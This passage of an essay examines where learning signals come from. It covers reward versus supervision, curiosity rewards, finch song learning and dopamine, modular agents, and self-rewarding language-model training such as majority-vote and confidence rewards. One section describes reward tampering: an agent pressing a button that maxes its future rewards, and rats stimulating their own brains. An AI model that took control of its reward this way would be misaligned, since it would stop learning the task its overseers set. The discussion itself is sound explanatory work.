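2. Everything else that comes from outside reaches the system through its senses. This includes hunger and pain, which arrive as signals from the body.
3. A sensory signal is not yet a reward. It becomes one only if the system uses it to strengthen or weaken the behaviour that led to it.
4. The system therefore selects what it accepts as a reward.
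5. Learning is unsupervised if the system learns by itself, without an external teacher. Since the system controls both its connections and its reward, even learning from reward is unsupervised at its basis.

The third step is correct and easy to overlook. So far the panel has returned a number, but a real robot would see something like a green lamp after a correct press and a red one after a mistake. Something in the robot has to turn green into 1 and red into 0. If an engineer swapped the two numbers, the same panel would train the robot to avoid the correct buttons.

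The fourth step is harder to accept. It follows from the third if "select" means only that a mechanism inside the system turns some signals into rewards. But when an instructor calls out "five", the robot also needs a mechanism that treats the sound as a target answer. In this weak sense an autonomous system selects its teachers as well as its rewards, so by this argument all its learning is unsupervised. Gros accepts that conclusion, but it follows from the definition of supervision rather than from anything special about reward.

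If "select" means that the system could have chosen differently, the argument's claim is stronger but conflicts with the usual theory. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook, places the reward outside the agent. The chapter presumes that animals and robots compute their rewards inside their bodies, but it treats the reward as external to the agent, just as it treats muscles and sense organs as part of the environment. It generally counts whatever the agent cannot change arbitrarily as outside the agent, and the reward must lie outside because it defines the agent's task.

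The boundary between an agent and its environment marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent may know exactly how its reward works and still be unable to change it, just as somebody can understand a Rubik's cube without being able to solve it.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as the agent. Gros's cognitive system includes the processes that turn signals into rewards, while Sutton and Barto's agent is only the part that learns to get those rewards. The robot's mechanism for turning green into a reward of 1 is therefore inside Gros's system but outside Sutton and Barto's agent. Both accounts can describe the same machine, and neither implies that its learning part chose what to be rewarded for.

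Gros's own examples also suggest that a learner does not really choose its rewards. Animals do not have to learn that hunger and pain are bad, because their genes determine this, and Gros adds that a system with no built-in goals would have no purpose. The primer allows rewards to be either genetically fixed or internally generated. For example, we normally like to win at chess but may enjoy losing to our own child.

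These acquired preferences are the best evidence for selection, since no gene specifies who should win a chess game. But Gros explains them as learned associations with emotional control units, and genes determine the preferred activity levels of those units. In the paper on emotions, Gros suggests that an animal gets a reward when its behaviour brings a unit's activity back towards the preferred level, as when an angry person does something that reduces the anger. Gros calls this a working hypothesis and notes that no direct clinical evidence supports it in general. On this account, a person can come to value almost anything, but the process starts from values that the person did not select.

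### Where inherited rewards come from

Simulations can show how a reward might arise without a teacher supplying it or anyone choosing it. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated a population of creatures that had to find food and avoid predators. Each creature inherited two networks. One rated how good the creature's situation was and stayed fixed for life. The other controlled the creature's actions and learned from changes in that rating. The experimenters did not specify which ratings were correct, but creatures with useful ones tended to live long enough to reproduce. Populations that could both evolve and learn lasted longer than those that could do only one.

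An evolved reward need not match what evolution selects for. In 2009 Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto tested many reward functions on simulated agents and ranked them by how well the agents fed themselves over their lives. In one experiment, food came in boxes, but only during the second half of an agent's life. The best reward functions favoured opening boxes as well as eating. Agents therefore learned to open boxes before the food arrived, which a reward for eating alone gave them no reason to do.

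The same reasoning explains why animals like certain tastes. They cannot measure the nutritional value of most foods or count their future descendants, so they evolved rewards based on things they can sense. These rewards can mislead an animal when its surroundings change, as a taste for sugar does where sugar is plentiful.

Each creature in these simulations produces its own reward, but the history of its population or the experimenter's search selected that reward before the creature's life began. The creature has no external teacher, because nobody tells it which move to make or adjusts its connections while it lives. Gros is therefore right on one important point, that an autonomous agent can learn from reward without a teacher. But the argument does not show that the agent chooses its rewards. "Unsupervised" is also a misleading name for this kind of learning, because an agent with an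 inherited reward still receives a judgement of its actions, while an agent that only watches the lights does not.

### Curiosity as an internal reward

Inherited rewards such as food may be too rare to learn from. If an agent has to choose correctly between two options twenty times in a row to get any reward, random exploration will succeed about once in a million attempts. Dupoux and colleagues list curiosity, novelty and empowerment (roughly, the ability to influence what happens next) as rewards that an agent can generate internally. Sutton told Patel that an animal's reward should include increasing understanding of its environment, as well as pleasure and the avoidance of pain.

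A common form of curiosity rewards the agent for being surprised. The agent predicts what it will observe after an action, and its reward is the squared error of the prediction:

*r* = ‖*ŝ* − *s*‖²

Here *ŝ* is the predicted observation and *s* is the actual one. The prediction is self-supervised, and its error serves as a reward for the policy. As the agent learns to predict what it will observe in a place, the reward there shrinks, so the agent has a reason to go elsewhere.

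The formula fails on unpredictable noise. Suppose a corridor gives a reward of 1 on the first visit, and each visit reduces the prediction error by 10%, which reduces the reward, its square, by 19%. Nearby is a screen whose brightness changes at random with a variance of 0.25. Even the best possible prediction, the average brightness, leaves an average reward of 0.25. By the eighth visit, the corridor gives only 0.23, and from then on the screen gives more on average. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

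In 1991, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed one solution, which is to reward the agent for improvement in its predictions instead of for prediction error. A screen of random noise then gives no reward on average once the agent has learned its average brightness. But the agent has to measure its progress reliably, which is difficult when the errors fluctuate and learning is slow.

In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues proposed another solution. Their agent learned to work out which action it had taken from the observations before and after it, and then predicted only the features that were useful for this. It learned to ignore things unrelated to its actions, such as leaves moving in the wind. The method can fail when the agent controls something random. In 2018 Yuri Burda, Pathak and colleagues put a television with random pictures in a simulated maze, and learning slowed sharply when the agent could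 change the channel.

Gros's account of emotions suggests a different kind of rule, under which an artificial system might get "bored" if its senses had not driven its internal activity for a long time, and "stressed" if they drove it continuously. Either state would produce a signal to change its behaviour. Such an agent would have no reason to seek unlimited surprise, and it would leave the noisy screen if the screen kept it too active. But its designer would have to choose how much of this activity the agent prefers.

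Curiosity is the clearest case of a reward that an agent makes for itself, because the same event can stop being rewarding once the agent has learned to predict it. The agent still does not choose the formula that turns prediction errors into reward. It also should not have full control over its predictions, since an agent that could deliberately keep them bad would always be surprised and would have no need to explore.

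### When an agent can rewrite its reward

Suppose the panel has an eighth button, which sets all the agent's future rewards to 1,000. With γ at 0.9, an agent that presses the correct button for every light can expect a return of 10, while pressing the eighth button once brings a return of 10,000. An ordinary reinforcement learner that tries the eighth button will therefore learn to prefer it.

After that, the rewards carry no information about the lights. Every button pays 1,000, so a policy gradient whose baseline has adjusted has nothing left to correct, and the agent keeps whatever habits it happens to have. It receives the largest possible reward and learns nothing more about the task. This is why Sutton and Barto put the reward beyond the agent's arbitrary control. (Language models that earn rewards from their own confidence, or from agreement among their own answers, have a milder version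 of the problem.)

Experiments on animals have come close to this. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever that stimulated certain parts of their own brains. In 1965 Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy gave hungry rats a short daily session with two levers, one for food and one for stimulation. Some rats spent so much of the session on stimulation that they starved. These rats could not choose what their brains treated as rewarding, but they could trigger the reward signal without its normal causes.

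An agent that can change its reward will not necessarily do so. Tom Everitt and colleagues showed in 2016 that its choice depends on how it evaluates the future. If the agent judges a plan by the rewards it will eventually receive, pressing the eighth button is a good choice. But if it understands what the button does and judges the plan by its present reward function, pressing it is a mistake, because it leads to fewer correct presses later. To be protected in this way, the agent must be able to predict the effects of changing itself. A simple learner that tries the button by accident gets the high reward before it understands what the button does.

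An animal's body also limits what it can determine for itself. Gros defines survival in terms of variables, such as hunger, that have to stay within a certain range. An agent that learned to set its hunger signal to zero would stop getting the feedback that teaches it to find food, but its body would still need to eat.

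## Agents whose parts teach one another

A hunger signal comes from inside the animal but from outside the part of the brain that learns to find food. That part can learn from the signal in the same way whether it comes from the body, another brain region or a trainer. Supervised and reinforcement learning can therefore occur inside an agent with no external teacher, because one module can supply the answers or rewards from which another learns. In Gros's view, an autonomous system as a whole learns unsupervised, but the different forms of learning become significant again once we divide the system into modules.

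### Three modules and a broadcast signal

Gros holds that even a rudimentary cognitive system needs at least three types of module. One type represents the environment and learns unsupervised. Another builds a model of the environment by "internal supervised learning", for example by learning to predict the next sensory input. The third selects actions and learns from reward or from errors.

Suppose the agent at the panel has all three modules. Its representation module sorts camera images into seven lights. Its prediction module learns whether a green or a red lamp follows each combination of light and button, and its action module picks the button. Once the prediction module has learned that button five turns the lamp green for the third light, it can pass "five" to the action module as a label. The action module then learns by supervision and needs no reward.

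The agent as a whole had to find button five by trial and error, and the minimum average of 21 mistakes still applies, however many modules it has. One module can turn a judgement into an answer for another, but only by using information the agent has received about the buttons.

Gros also describes a broadcast signal, which he calls diffusive control. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin spread through whole regions of the brain instead of passing from one neuron to the next, and they adjust slow variables there, such as firing thresholds and learning rates. One of Gros's examples is the signal that weakens recently active synapses after a mistake. For everything else, Gros wants each connection to use only local information. This requirement rules out backpropagation, the standard way to train networks with many layers, because backpropagation minimises an error that depends on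 the whole network.

A broadcast can also control when learning happens. In *Learning in cognitive systems with autonomous dynamics*, Gros and Kaczor (2008) simulated a network whose groups of units switch on one after another, even without input. Such a network risks learning spurious connections between what it senses and whatever it happened to be doing at the time, so they let it learn only when the input affected its activity.

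Each unit in the network has a growth rate. Its activity rises if the rate is positive and falls if the rate is negative. An active input adds about 0.5 to the rate. While one group of units is clearly dominant, the other units have rates near −1, so the input leaves those rates negative and has no effect. During a switch from one group to another, many rates are close to zero. The input can then raise a unit's rate from −0.2 to 0.3, and this change of sign contributes to a signal for the whole network. When the signal is strong enough, the connections from the input can change.

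Gros and Kaczor tested the network on images that combined horizontal and vertical bars on a grid of 25 points. After about 200 noisy images, it had learned to separate the individual bars. They note that standard algorithms routinely use 10,000 or more training images, but they did not run a direct comparison. The broadcast in this network only determines when the network may learn. It contains neither an answer nor a grade, so the content of what the network learns comes from the images.

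### Doya's map of the brain

In 1999 the neuroscientist Kenji Doya proposed that three large parts of the brain each specialise in a different kind of learning: supervised, unsupervised or reinforcement. Gros's primer mentions the same pairing as one possibility.

| Brain region | Kind of learning | Training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | Supervised | Errors, which arrive through climbing fibres |
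| Basal ganglia | Reinforcement | Reward prediction errors, which dopamine neurons send |
| Cerebral cortex | Unsupervised | Statistical patterns in the input |

Doya's proposal was attractive because it classified the cerebellum, basal ganglia and cortex by how they learn. Older accounts held that the cerebellum and basal ganglia handled movement and the cortex handled thought, which made it hard to explain why all three are active during both. Under Doya's proposal, a task can use all three because it needs several kinds of learning. If a finger lands to the left of a button, for example, climbing fibres can signal the direction of the error, while dopamine signals only that the press went worse than expected.

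Later experiments found reward signals in the cerebellum too. In 2017 Mark Wagner and colleagues recorded from granule cells, which provide input to the cerebellum's main circuit, in mice that moved a handle to get sugar water. Some of the cells responded to the reward or its absence, and others were active while the mouse waited for it. This is compatible with Doya's scheme, because a supervised learner's inputs can include information about rewards. In 2019 Dimitar Kostadinov and colleagues reported reward signals in the climbing fibres themselves, which is a more serious problem for the scheme because these fibres are supposed to carry the errors. But a fibre that responds to an unexpected reward could be training the cerebellum to predict rewards, and prediction has the form of supervised learning.

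Dopamine, too, responds to more than reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, measured its release in rats that learned to associate neutral cues with each other before any of the cues predicted a reward. In two parts of the striatum, the main input region of the basal ganglia, dopamine release tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues as well as reward.

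In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained mice to choose between two actions according to a sound. In the tail of the striatum, dopamine signalled an action prediction error, the difference between what the mouse did and what it usually did after that sound. The signal did not depend on whether the action was good. The researchers manipulated the signal and showed that it strengthens associations between sounds and actions that the mouse repeats.

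An action prediction error works like a label that the agent gets from its own behaviour. If the agent at the panel presses button two, the error for that button is 1 minus its predicted probability, just as if an instructor had named it. With no other signal, an agent would turn its first few guesses into habits, right or wrong. But if a second module learns from reward and already gets the agent to press the right button 95% of the time, the habit module will learn mostly correct presses and can later produce them without using the reward. This agrees with Greenstreet and colleagues' conclusion that action prediction errors cannot support reward-guided learning on their own, but can stabilise what has been learned from reward prediction errors.

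The basal ganglia therefore seem to contain one learner that needs rewards and another that copies the behaviour the first one learns. Doya's three kinds of signal remain a useful guide to what a circuit can learn, but the evidence no longer supports assigning one kind to each brain region.

### How a finch learns its song

A male zebra finch learns his song from an adult male, called the tutor. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) describes two phases. In the sensory phase, the young bird memorises the tutor's song. In the sensorimotor phase, he practises alone until his song resembles it. According to Duke University School of Medicine's *How songbirds learn to sing, one brain connection at a time*, the practice takes tens or even hundreds of thousands of attempts, without coaching or rewards.

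In the first phase, something in the bird apparently affects which of the sounds he hears become a model for his song. *Neural circuit for social authentication in song learning* (2022) reports that young birds learn well from a live tutor but poorly from passive exposure to a recording. They do better with recordings they can start themselves.

Practice also requires exploration, which for a bird means varying his song. Ölveczky, Andalman and Fee (2005), in *Vocal Experimentation in the Juvenile Songbird Requires a Basal Ganglia Circuit*, found that one source of this variation is LMAN, a brain area that connects a basal ganglia circuit to the song's motor pathway. When they shut LMAN down with drugs, young birds' songs quickly became much less variable. The variation returned when the drugs wore off.

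### The bird as its own critic

A bird that practises alone needs some way to evaluate its song. Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues, in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), looked for this evaluation by making adult birds hear mistakes they had not made. A computer detected a particular syllable as the bird sang it and, about 44% of the time, played a 50-millisecond burst of song-like sound over it. Meanwhile, the researchers recorded from 125 neurons in the ventral tegmental area, a source of dopamine, in 26 birds.

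Seventeen of the neurons responded to the distortion. Their firing fell by an average of 75% after a distorted syllable, and rose by 77% when the distortion could have occurred but did not. The researchers had traced 14 of the 125 neurons to Area X, the part of the basal ganglia involved in singing, and 13 of those 14 signalled errors.

The sound counted as a mistake only when it seemed to result from the bird's own singing. When the birds were not singing and heard recordings of their own song, the same neurons responded no differently to distorted and undistorted versions, which suggests that the neurons' response during singing was not simply a dislike of the noise.

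In a further test with ten birds, one syllable was distorted about 49% of the time and another about 20%. To compare the results with a simple prediction error, we can score a clean syllable as 1 and a distorted one as 0, and assume the bird expects the average.

| | Often distorted (49%) | Rarely distorted (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted error after a clean syllable | +0.49 | +0.20 |
| Measured change in firing | +67% | +22% |
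| Predicted error after a distorted syllable | −0.51 | −0.80 |
| Measured change in firing | −59% | −63% |

The increases fit the prediction well, but the decreases do not, because they are about the same size for both syllables. Gadagkar and colleagues point out that dopamine responses to disappointing rewards also vary only weakly with expectation. A likely reason is that a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero times a second, so its firing rate cannot fall much further to signal a larger disappointment.

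These birds were adults and their errors were artificial, but Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025) studied natural practice in six young males in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*. The birds lived with their parents until they were about 47 days old, by which time they would normally have memorised the tutor's song. The researchers then isolated them and measured dopamine in Area X from day 61 to day 100, as they practised a total of 25 different syllables.

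For each attempt at a syllable, Kasdin and colleagues calculated how close it was to the bird's eventual adult version, compared with the average of the previous 11 attempts. Dopamine rose after the best 10% of attempts for 24 of the 25 syllables, and fell after the worst 10% for all 25. The changes came about a quarter of a second after the start of the syllable. The song also tended to move, over the next several hundred attempts, towards the versions that had coincided with high dopamine. (An author correction later reported that a conversion error had clipped 15.9% of the audio data. The authors redid the analyses and their conclusions did not change.)

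Each attempt is compared with recent ones, so the standard changes with the bird's performance. If an attempt scores 0.6 when the recent average is 0.5, the error is +0.1. Once the average has reached 0.8, an equally good attempt produces an error of −0.2. The bird can keep improving towards a fixed memory because any given performance stops being rewarded as he gets better.

One weakness of the study is that it measured quality by the song the bird ended up with, not by the tutor's song. If dopamine reinforced arbitrary variations, the song would drift towards them, and attempts with high dopamine would still be closer to the adult version. Another analysis makes this less likely, because it found that when a young bird was adding a feature of the tutor's syllable to his own, attempts that included the feature came with more dopamine. But no one yet knows how the brain stores the tutor's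 song or compares it with the bird's own. *Tutor auditory memory for guiding sensorimotor learning in birdsong* (2024) describes possible routes, including one from an area that processes sound directly to the ventral tegmental area.

Kasdin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that dopamine causes the improvement, but other experiments suggest that it plays a causal role. A 2025 review, *Neural mechanism of dopamine modulating singing related behavior in songbirds*, reports that young birds copy their tutor poorly if they lose dopamine in Area X during the learning period. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, blocked dopamine signalling in adult birds just as each song sequence began, and the song gradually deteriorated. Dopamine therefore seems necessary for keeping a song as well as for learning it. These experiments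 do not show that changes in dopamine from one attempt to the next steer the learning. Showing that would require changing dopamine after selected attempts while a young bird is learning.

Duke Today's *A Hit of Dopamine Tells Baby Birds When Their Song Practice Is Paying Off* (2025) describes a separate team at Duke University that recorded dopamine in young finches, which were free to practise at will in individual soundproof rooms. Dopamine again tracked the quality of each attempt. The team also found that during singing, signals from the song's motor areas raise dopamine through another neuromodulator, acetylcholine. Learning required both neuromodulators, but only dopamine tracked quality, so a signal can be essential to learning without evaluating performance, as in Gros and Kaczor's network.

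### Which kind of learning is it?

The five questions from the start show where the two phases differ.

| Question | Memorising | Practising |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experience? | Mostly the tutor, who decides when and what to sing | The bird, by singing |
| Who supplies the signal? | The tutor | The bird's own evaluation |
| What information does it carry? | An example of the right sound | Whether an attempt was better or worse than expected |
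| When does it arrive? | As the bird hears the song | Within about a quarter of a second |
| Which outcomes change the learner? | None, since the bird has not yet attempted the song | Probably both good and bad attempts |

The phases give different answers to the first three questions, while delay makes little difference. The last question applies only to practice.

The tutor is an external teacher, because he supplies a correct answer that does not depend on what the young bird does. The answer is a sound, so the young bird faces the retargeting problem. The bird deals with it by turning the answer into a judgement, as an instructor at the panel does by reporting only "right" or "wrong". In the finch, however, the critic is inside the young bird and the teacher is outside, so the bird can go on learning for weeks after the tutor has gone.

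The conversion loses information. Comparing two sounds could in principle show that a note was too high, but a single rise or fall in dopamine does not show whether to raise or lower the pitch. This may be one reason practice takes so many attempts.

Some of the lost information may come back in another form. *A synaptic locus of song learning* (Schreiner, Brudner and colleagues, 2026) describes the hypothesis that synapses between the cortex and basal ganglia learn quickly, and that other circuits later make the changes permanent. In 2009 Aaron Andalman and Michale Fee found evidence for such a transfer. They used noise to make adult birds shift the pitch of a syllable, then shut down LMAN. Much of that day's change disappeared at once, but within about a day the motor pathway had learned a similar change and could produce it without LMAN. The basal ganglia circuit learns from judgements,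 but it seems to give the motor pathway something closer to an answer, a push in a particular direction. If so, the bird converts the tutor's answer into a judgement and then back into an answer, expressed in terms of movement.

Research on birdsong also shows that the broadcast signal has a limited role. *Place preference and vocal learning rely on distinct reinforcers in songbirds* (2018) notes that fewer than 15% of the dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area connect to the vocal motor system, and that these are the ones that carry vocal errors. In the study, short bursts of noise made birds avoid the syllable that triggered them but prefer the place where they heard them. Flashes of light made birds avoid a place but did not change their song. A single number sent to the whole brain could not explain the noise's opposite effects on song and place. The signal may still act as a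 broadcast within Area X, but different modules in the same bird have different rewards.

### Observation, action and a controller

Dupoux and colleagues propose that artificial agents should combine several kinds of learning. System A learns from observation, mainly by self-supervised prediction. System B learns from action, by reinforcement learning and planning. System M controls which of the two learns, when, and from what data.

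Systems A and B can each make up for what the other lacks. System A gives System B a compact description of the world, predictions of what System B's actions will do, and prediction errors that can serve as rewards for curiosity. In CURL, for example, an agent learned to play Atari games from compact representations of the screen and did as well as one given hand-coded descriptions of the game. System B gives System A better data, for example by moving the eyes or head to look at something informative.

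System M receives a few summary signals, rather than the images or motor commands themselves, and opens or closes the connections between the other parts. Some of these signals concern the agent's knowledge, such as uncertainty, and some concern its body, such as pain or low energy. Others come from built-in detectors for important events. These detectors can be very simple. Dupoux and colleagues note that infants' preference for faces amounts to a preference for a dark T-shape on a white background. The finch's preference for live tutors could similarly be a rule that sends only some sounds to memory.

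In current AI systems, people do most of System M's work. Engineers decide when a language model should stop predicting text and start learning from rewards, and what data it should get in each stage. Dupoux and colleagues want the agent to make these decisions while it operates. They acknowledge that the full architecture is only a blueprint, although researchers have built separate pieces, such as curiosity rewards and methods for choosing informative data.

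### Has the teacher gone or moved?

Systems A and B change throughout the agent's life, but System M does not. Dupoux and colleagues propose to hardwire its rules and to find them by simulated evolution:

1. A set of numbers, φ, plays the part of a genome. It specifies System M and the starting parameters of Systems A and B.
2. The agent lives in a simulated environment, where Systems A and B learn under System M's control.
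3. At the end of its life, a fitness function gives the agent a score.
4. An outer process adjusts φ to improve the scores of later agents.

Like the creatures in Ackley and Littman's simulation, such an agent has no external teacher during its life. But the outer process sets every parameter it starts with, including the rules that determine what it will learn from. If we treat the whole lineage as the learner, the outer process is a supervising teacher by Gros's definition, because it changes the learner directly.

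The outer process, however, receives much less information than a teacher would provide. A fitness score for a whole life is evaluative feedback with an extreme credit-assignment problem. The teacher who supplies answers is therefore gone, but a critic remains in the outer process. In nature, that critic is survival and reproduction. In the proposal, people write the fitness function and build the environments, so they still determine what counts as a successful life.

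This critic also needs a lot of data, because a complete life provides only one data point. Dupoux and colleagues expect the outer process to need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of data points. That is at least a trillion data points in total. They think fully autonomous learners with broad abilities are probably decades away.

Dupoux and colleagues argue that a controller can still lead to new ways of learning, such as those people acquire at school, even though its rules are fixed. A rule to pay attention to trustworthy speakers, for example, lets a child take in instructions that did not exist when the rule evolved. Similarly, the finch can inherit a tendency to copy a tutor without inheriting any particular tutor's song. But a fixed rule can also fail in a new environment, and nothing the agent experiences will then correct it. Dupoux and colleagues recognise this danger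 and compare it to addiction in animals.

Letting System M learn would not remove the difficulty, because System M would then need its own training signal. Another module could supply that signal, but if that module also learned, it would need a signal too. The agent therefore needs at least one rule it did not learn, unless someone outside keeps correcting the agent.

*Learning Beyond Optimization* (Ran, 2026) tries to avoid specifying any goal. In its simulation, a "stress" variable builds up when the system's internal activity stagnates or fails to form recognisable patterns. Once stress passes a threshold, the system's structure changes, then it explores again. The simulation produced separate episodes of change without external data or an explicit objective. But it had no task, so it does not show that these changes would help an agent do anything. Ran also had to decide which patterns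 of activity count as unhealthy, and the system could not revise that decision.

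## Language models that set their own tasks and judge their own answers

AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, also has parts that train one another, but the rules of the game decide what counts as success, and none of the parts can change that. It learned chess, shogi and Go from the rules alone, without human games. In a match of 1,000 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 155 and lost 6.

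Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability *p*(*m*) for each legal move *m*, along with an estimate *v* of the final result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). Before each move, a search explores hundreds of continuations with the network's help and arrives at better move probabilities, *q*(*m*). AlphaZero plays both sides to the end of the game and gets the result, *z*, from the rules. Apart from a small penalty on large weights, training then reduces

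(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *q*(*m*) log *p*(*m*)

The sum, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy loss with targets that come from the search, so the network learns its moves by supervision from another part of the program. The only outside information AlphaZero gets is the rules, which determine what each move leads to and who has won. Self-play is older than AlphaZero. *SPADE* (2026), which proposes a version for language models, mentions TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s that learned by playing against itself.

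The source of the training signal is harder to identify for language models, so it helps to ask who or what sets the task, attempts it and judges the attempt. AlphaZero sets and attempts its own tasks, and the rules determine whether an attempt succeeds. In all the methods below, the model makes the attempts, so the methods differ in who or what sets the tasks and judges the attempts.

### People and programs as judges

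No rule decides whether an explanation is clear or a letter tactful. For tasks like these, developers show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choice. It gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual version, the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The language model then learns by reinforcement from the scores. People judge only a sample of answers, and the reward model extends their judgement to answers that nobody has read. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, note that collecting the comparisons is expensive and that the results may be biased.

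In mathematics and programming, a verifier can replace the human judge. The simplest kind compares the model's final answer with a reference answer and returns 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The reference comes from someone who knew the answer, but the model receives only the 1 or 0.

Other verifiers need no reference answer, because checking an answer is often easier than finding one. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of integrals, which may be hard to find but which a program can check by calculating values at a few points. But somebody still has to design the verifier. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a limit on how far such training can scale.

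### Judging by majority vote

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *TTRL*, uses questions without reference answers. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the same question 64 times, with some randomness.
2. A program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one.
3. The program selects 32 of the attempts. Those that match the most common answer get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.
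4. GRPO adjusts the model's parameters.
5. When the question comes up again, the updated model votes afresh, so the label may change.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model makes five independent attempts that are each right with a probability of 0.6. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If each attempt has a 0.4 probability of being right, the same sum gives 0.32, so the vote is less likely to be right than a single attempt. More attempts widen the gap between the two. With 65 attempts, the majority is right about 95% of the time if each attempt is right 60% of the time, and about 5% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general formula for the probability that the majority is right. This probability approaches 1 as the number of attempts grows,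 provided each is right more than half the time.

When there are many possible answers, the right one can win a vote by being the most common, even if most of the votes are wrong. If a model is right 30% of the time and its errors are scattered, the right answer will usually win. But a beginner at the panel presses all seven buttons equally often, so a vote among its choices picks a button at random, no matter how many choices are counted.

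Training then strengthens whichever answer leads. Let *p* be the model's probability of giving the majority answer, and let β be the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. He and colleagues show that if training on one vote ran to completion, *p* would become

*p*e^(1/β) / (*p*e^(1/β) + 1 − *p*)

This multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). In practice, each round moves the model only part of the way to those odds. The table assumes that each round doubles the odds and that there are enough votes for the leading answer to win every time.

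| Rounds of training | Chance of being right if the right answer leads | Chance of being right if the wrong answer leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% |
| 4 | 96% | 4% |

He et al. prove that if the leading answer never changes, the model ends up giving only that answer. They also trained a small model on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confidence. On 22 of them, the model kept its original answer and became more confident in it, whether or not it was correct.

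But voting can work very well over a whole set of questions. Zuo and colleagues trained models on each test's questions, without the answers, then measured how often a single attempt was right.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
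| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |

The gains were large on the first three tests, which cover mathematics, but small or absent on GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions.

### How wrong votes can cancel out

Making each question's leading answer more likely cannot explain all of the improvement. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that the majority vote of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was right on 66.4% of the MATH-500 problems before training and 85.2% afterwards, so the majority answer to some problems must have changed from wrong to right.

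They attribute this to the questions sharing parameters. Each update combines a batch of questions, and a question's own vote accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question, with the other questions accounting for the rest. A wrong label therefore does little harm unless many wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

To see why, suppose every question contributes a push of 1 in a shared, useful direction and a push of 5 in its own random direction. Over 100 questions, the useful pushes add up to 100, while the random ones add up to about 5 × √100, or 50. Over 10,000 questions, the totals are 10,000 and about 500.

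Random errors in the rewards cancel in a similar way. Suppose a fraction ε of the rewards flip from 1 to 0 or from 0 to 1. An answer that should get a reward *r* then gets, on average,

(1 − ε)*r* + ε(1 − *r*) = ε + (1 − 2ε)*r*

The baseline removes the constant ε. The average update keeps the right direction, but its size is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, so flipping 30% of the rewards reduces it to 40% of the original.

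Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing the directions of two average updates, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the estimate was 1.01, which is within the margin of error of 1. When they flipped 20% according to the length of the answer, it fell to 0.29, and when they flipped 31% this way, it fell to −0.13. Majority votes behaved like random flips, and in five models their average update pointed in the same direction as the update from the true answers.

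Training on true answers still worked better than training on voted labels. After 20 steps on the same questions, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voted labels and to 84.5% with true answers. In an earlier comparison, doubling the number of questions per update did not close the gap. Small errors may build up from one step to the next, and Wilson and colleagues found that they accumulate slightly faster than expected by chance.

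None of this would help the agent with a table of 49 scores, because its lights share no parameters.

### Confidence as a reward

Intuitor, the method that Zhao and colleagues introduced, doesn't need a vote. At each token, it compares the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the *V* tokens in the vocabulary:

(1/*V*) Σ log((1/*V*)/*p*ⱼ)

An answer's reward is the average score of its tokens. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0, a split of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% scores 0.43, and a split of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% scores 2.08. The score does not depend on which token has the high probability or whether the answer is right.

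Zhao and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems with three kinds of reward. MATH500 and GSM8K test mathematics, while CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench test programming.

| Source of reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | CRUXEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 54.4% | 23.6% | 9.3% |
| True answers | 82.6% | 63.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% |
| Most common answer | 82.0% | 63.6% | 29.9% | 8.6% |
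| Confidence | 79.2% | 61.2% | 41.6% | 15.3% |

Rewarding a model's confidence worked nearly as well as rewarding correct answers in mathematics, and better in programming, which was not part of the training. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to rewarding the whole text instead of only its final answer.

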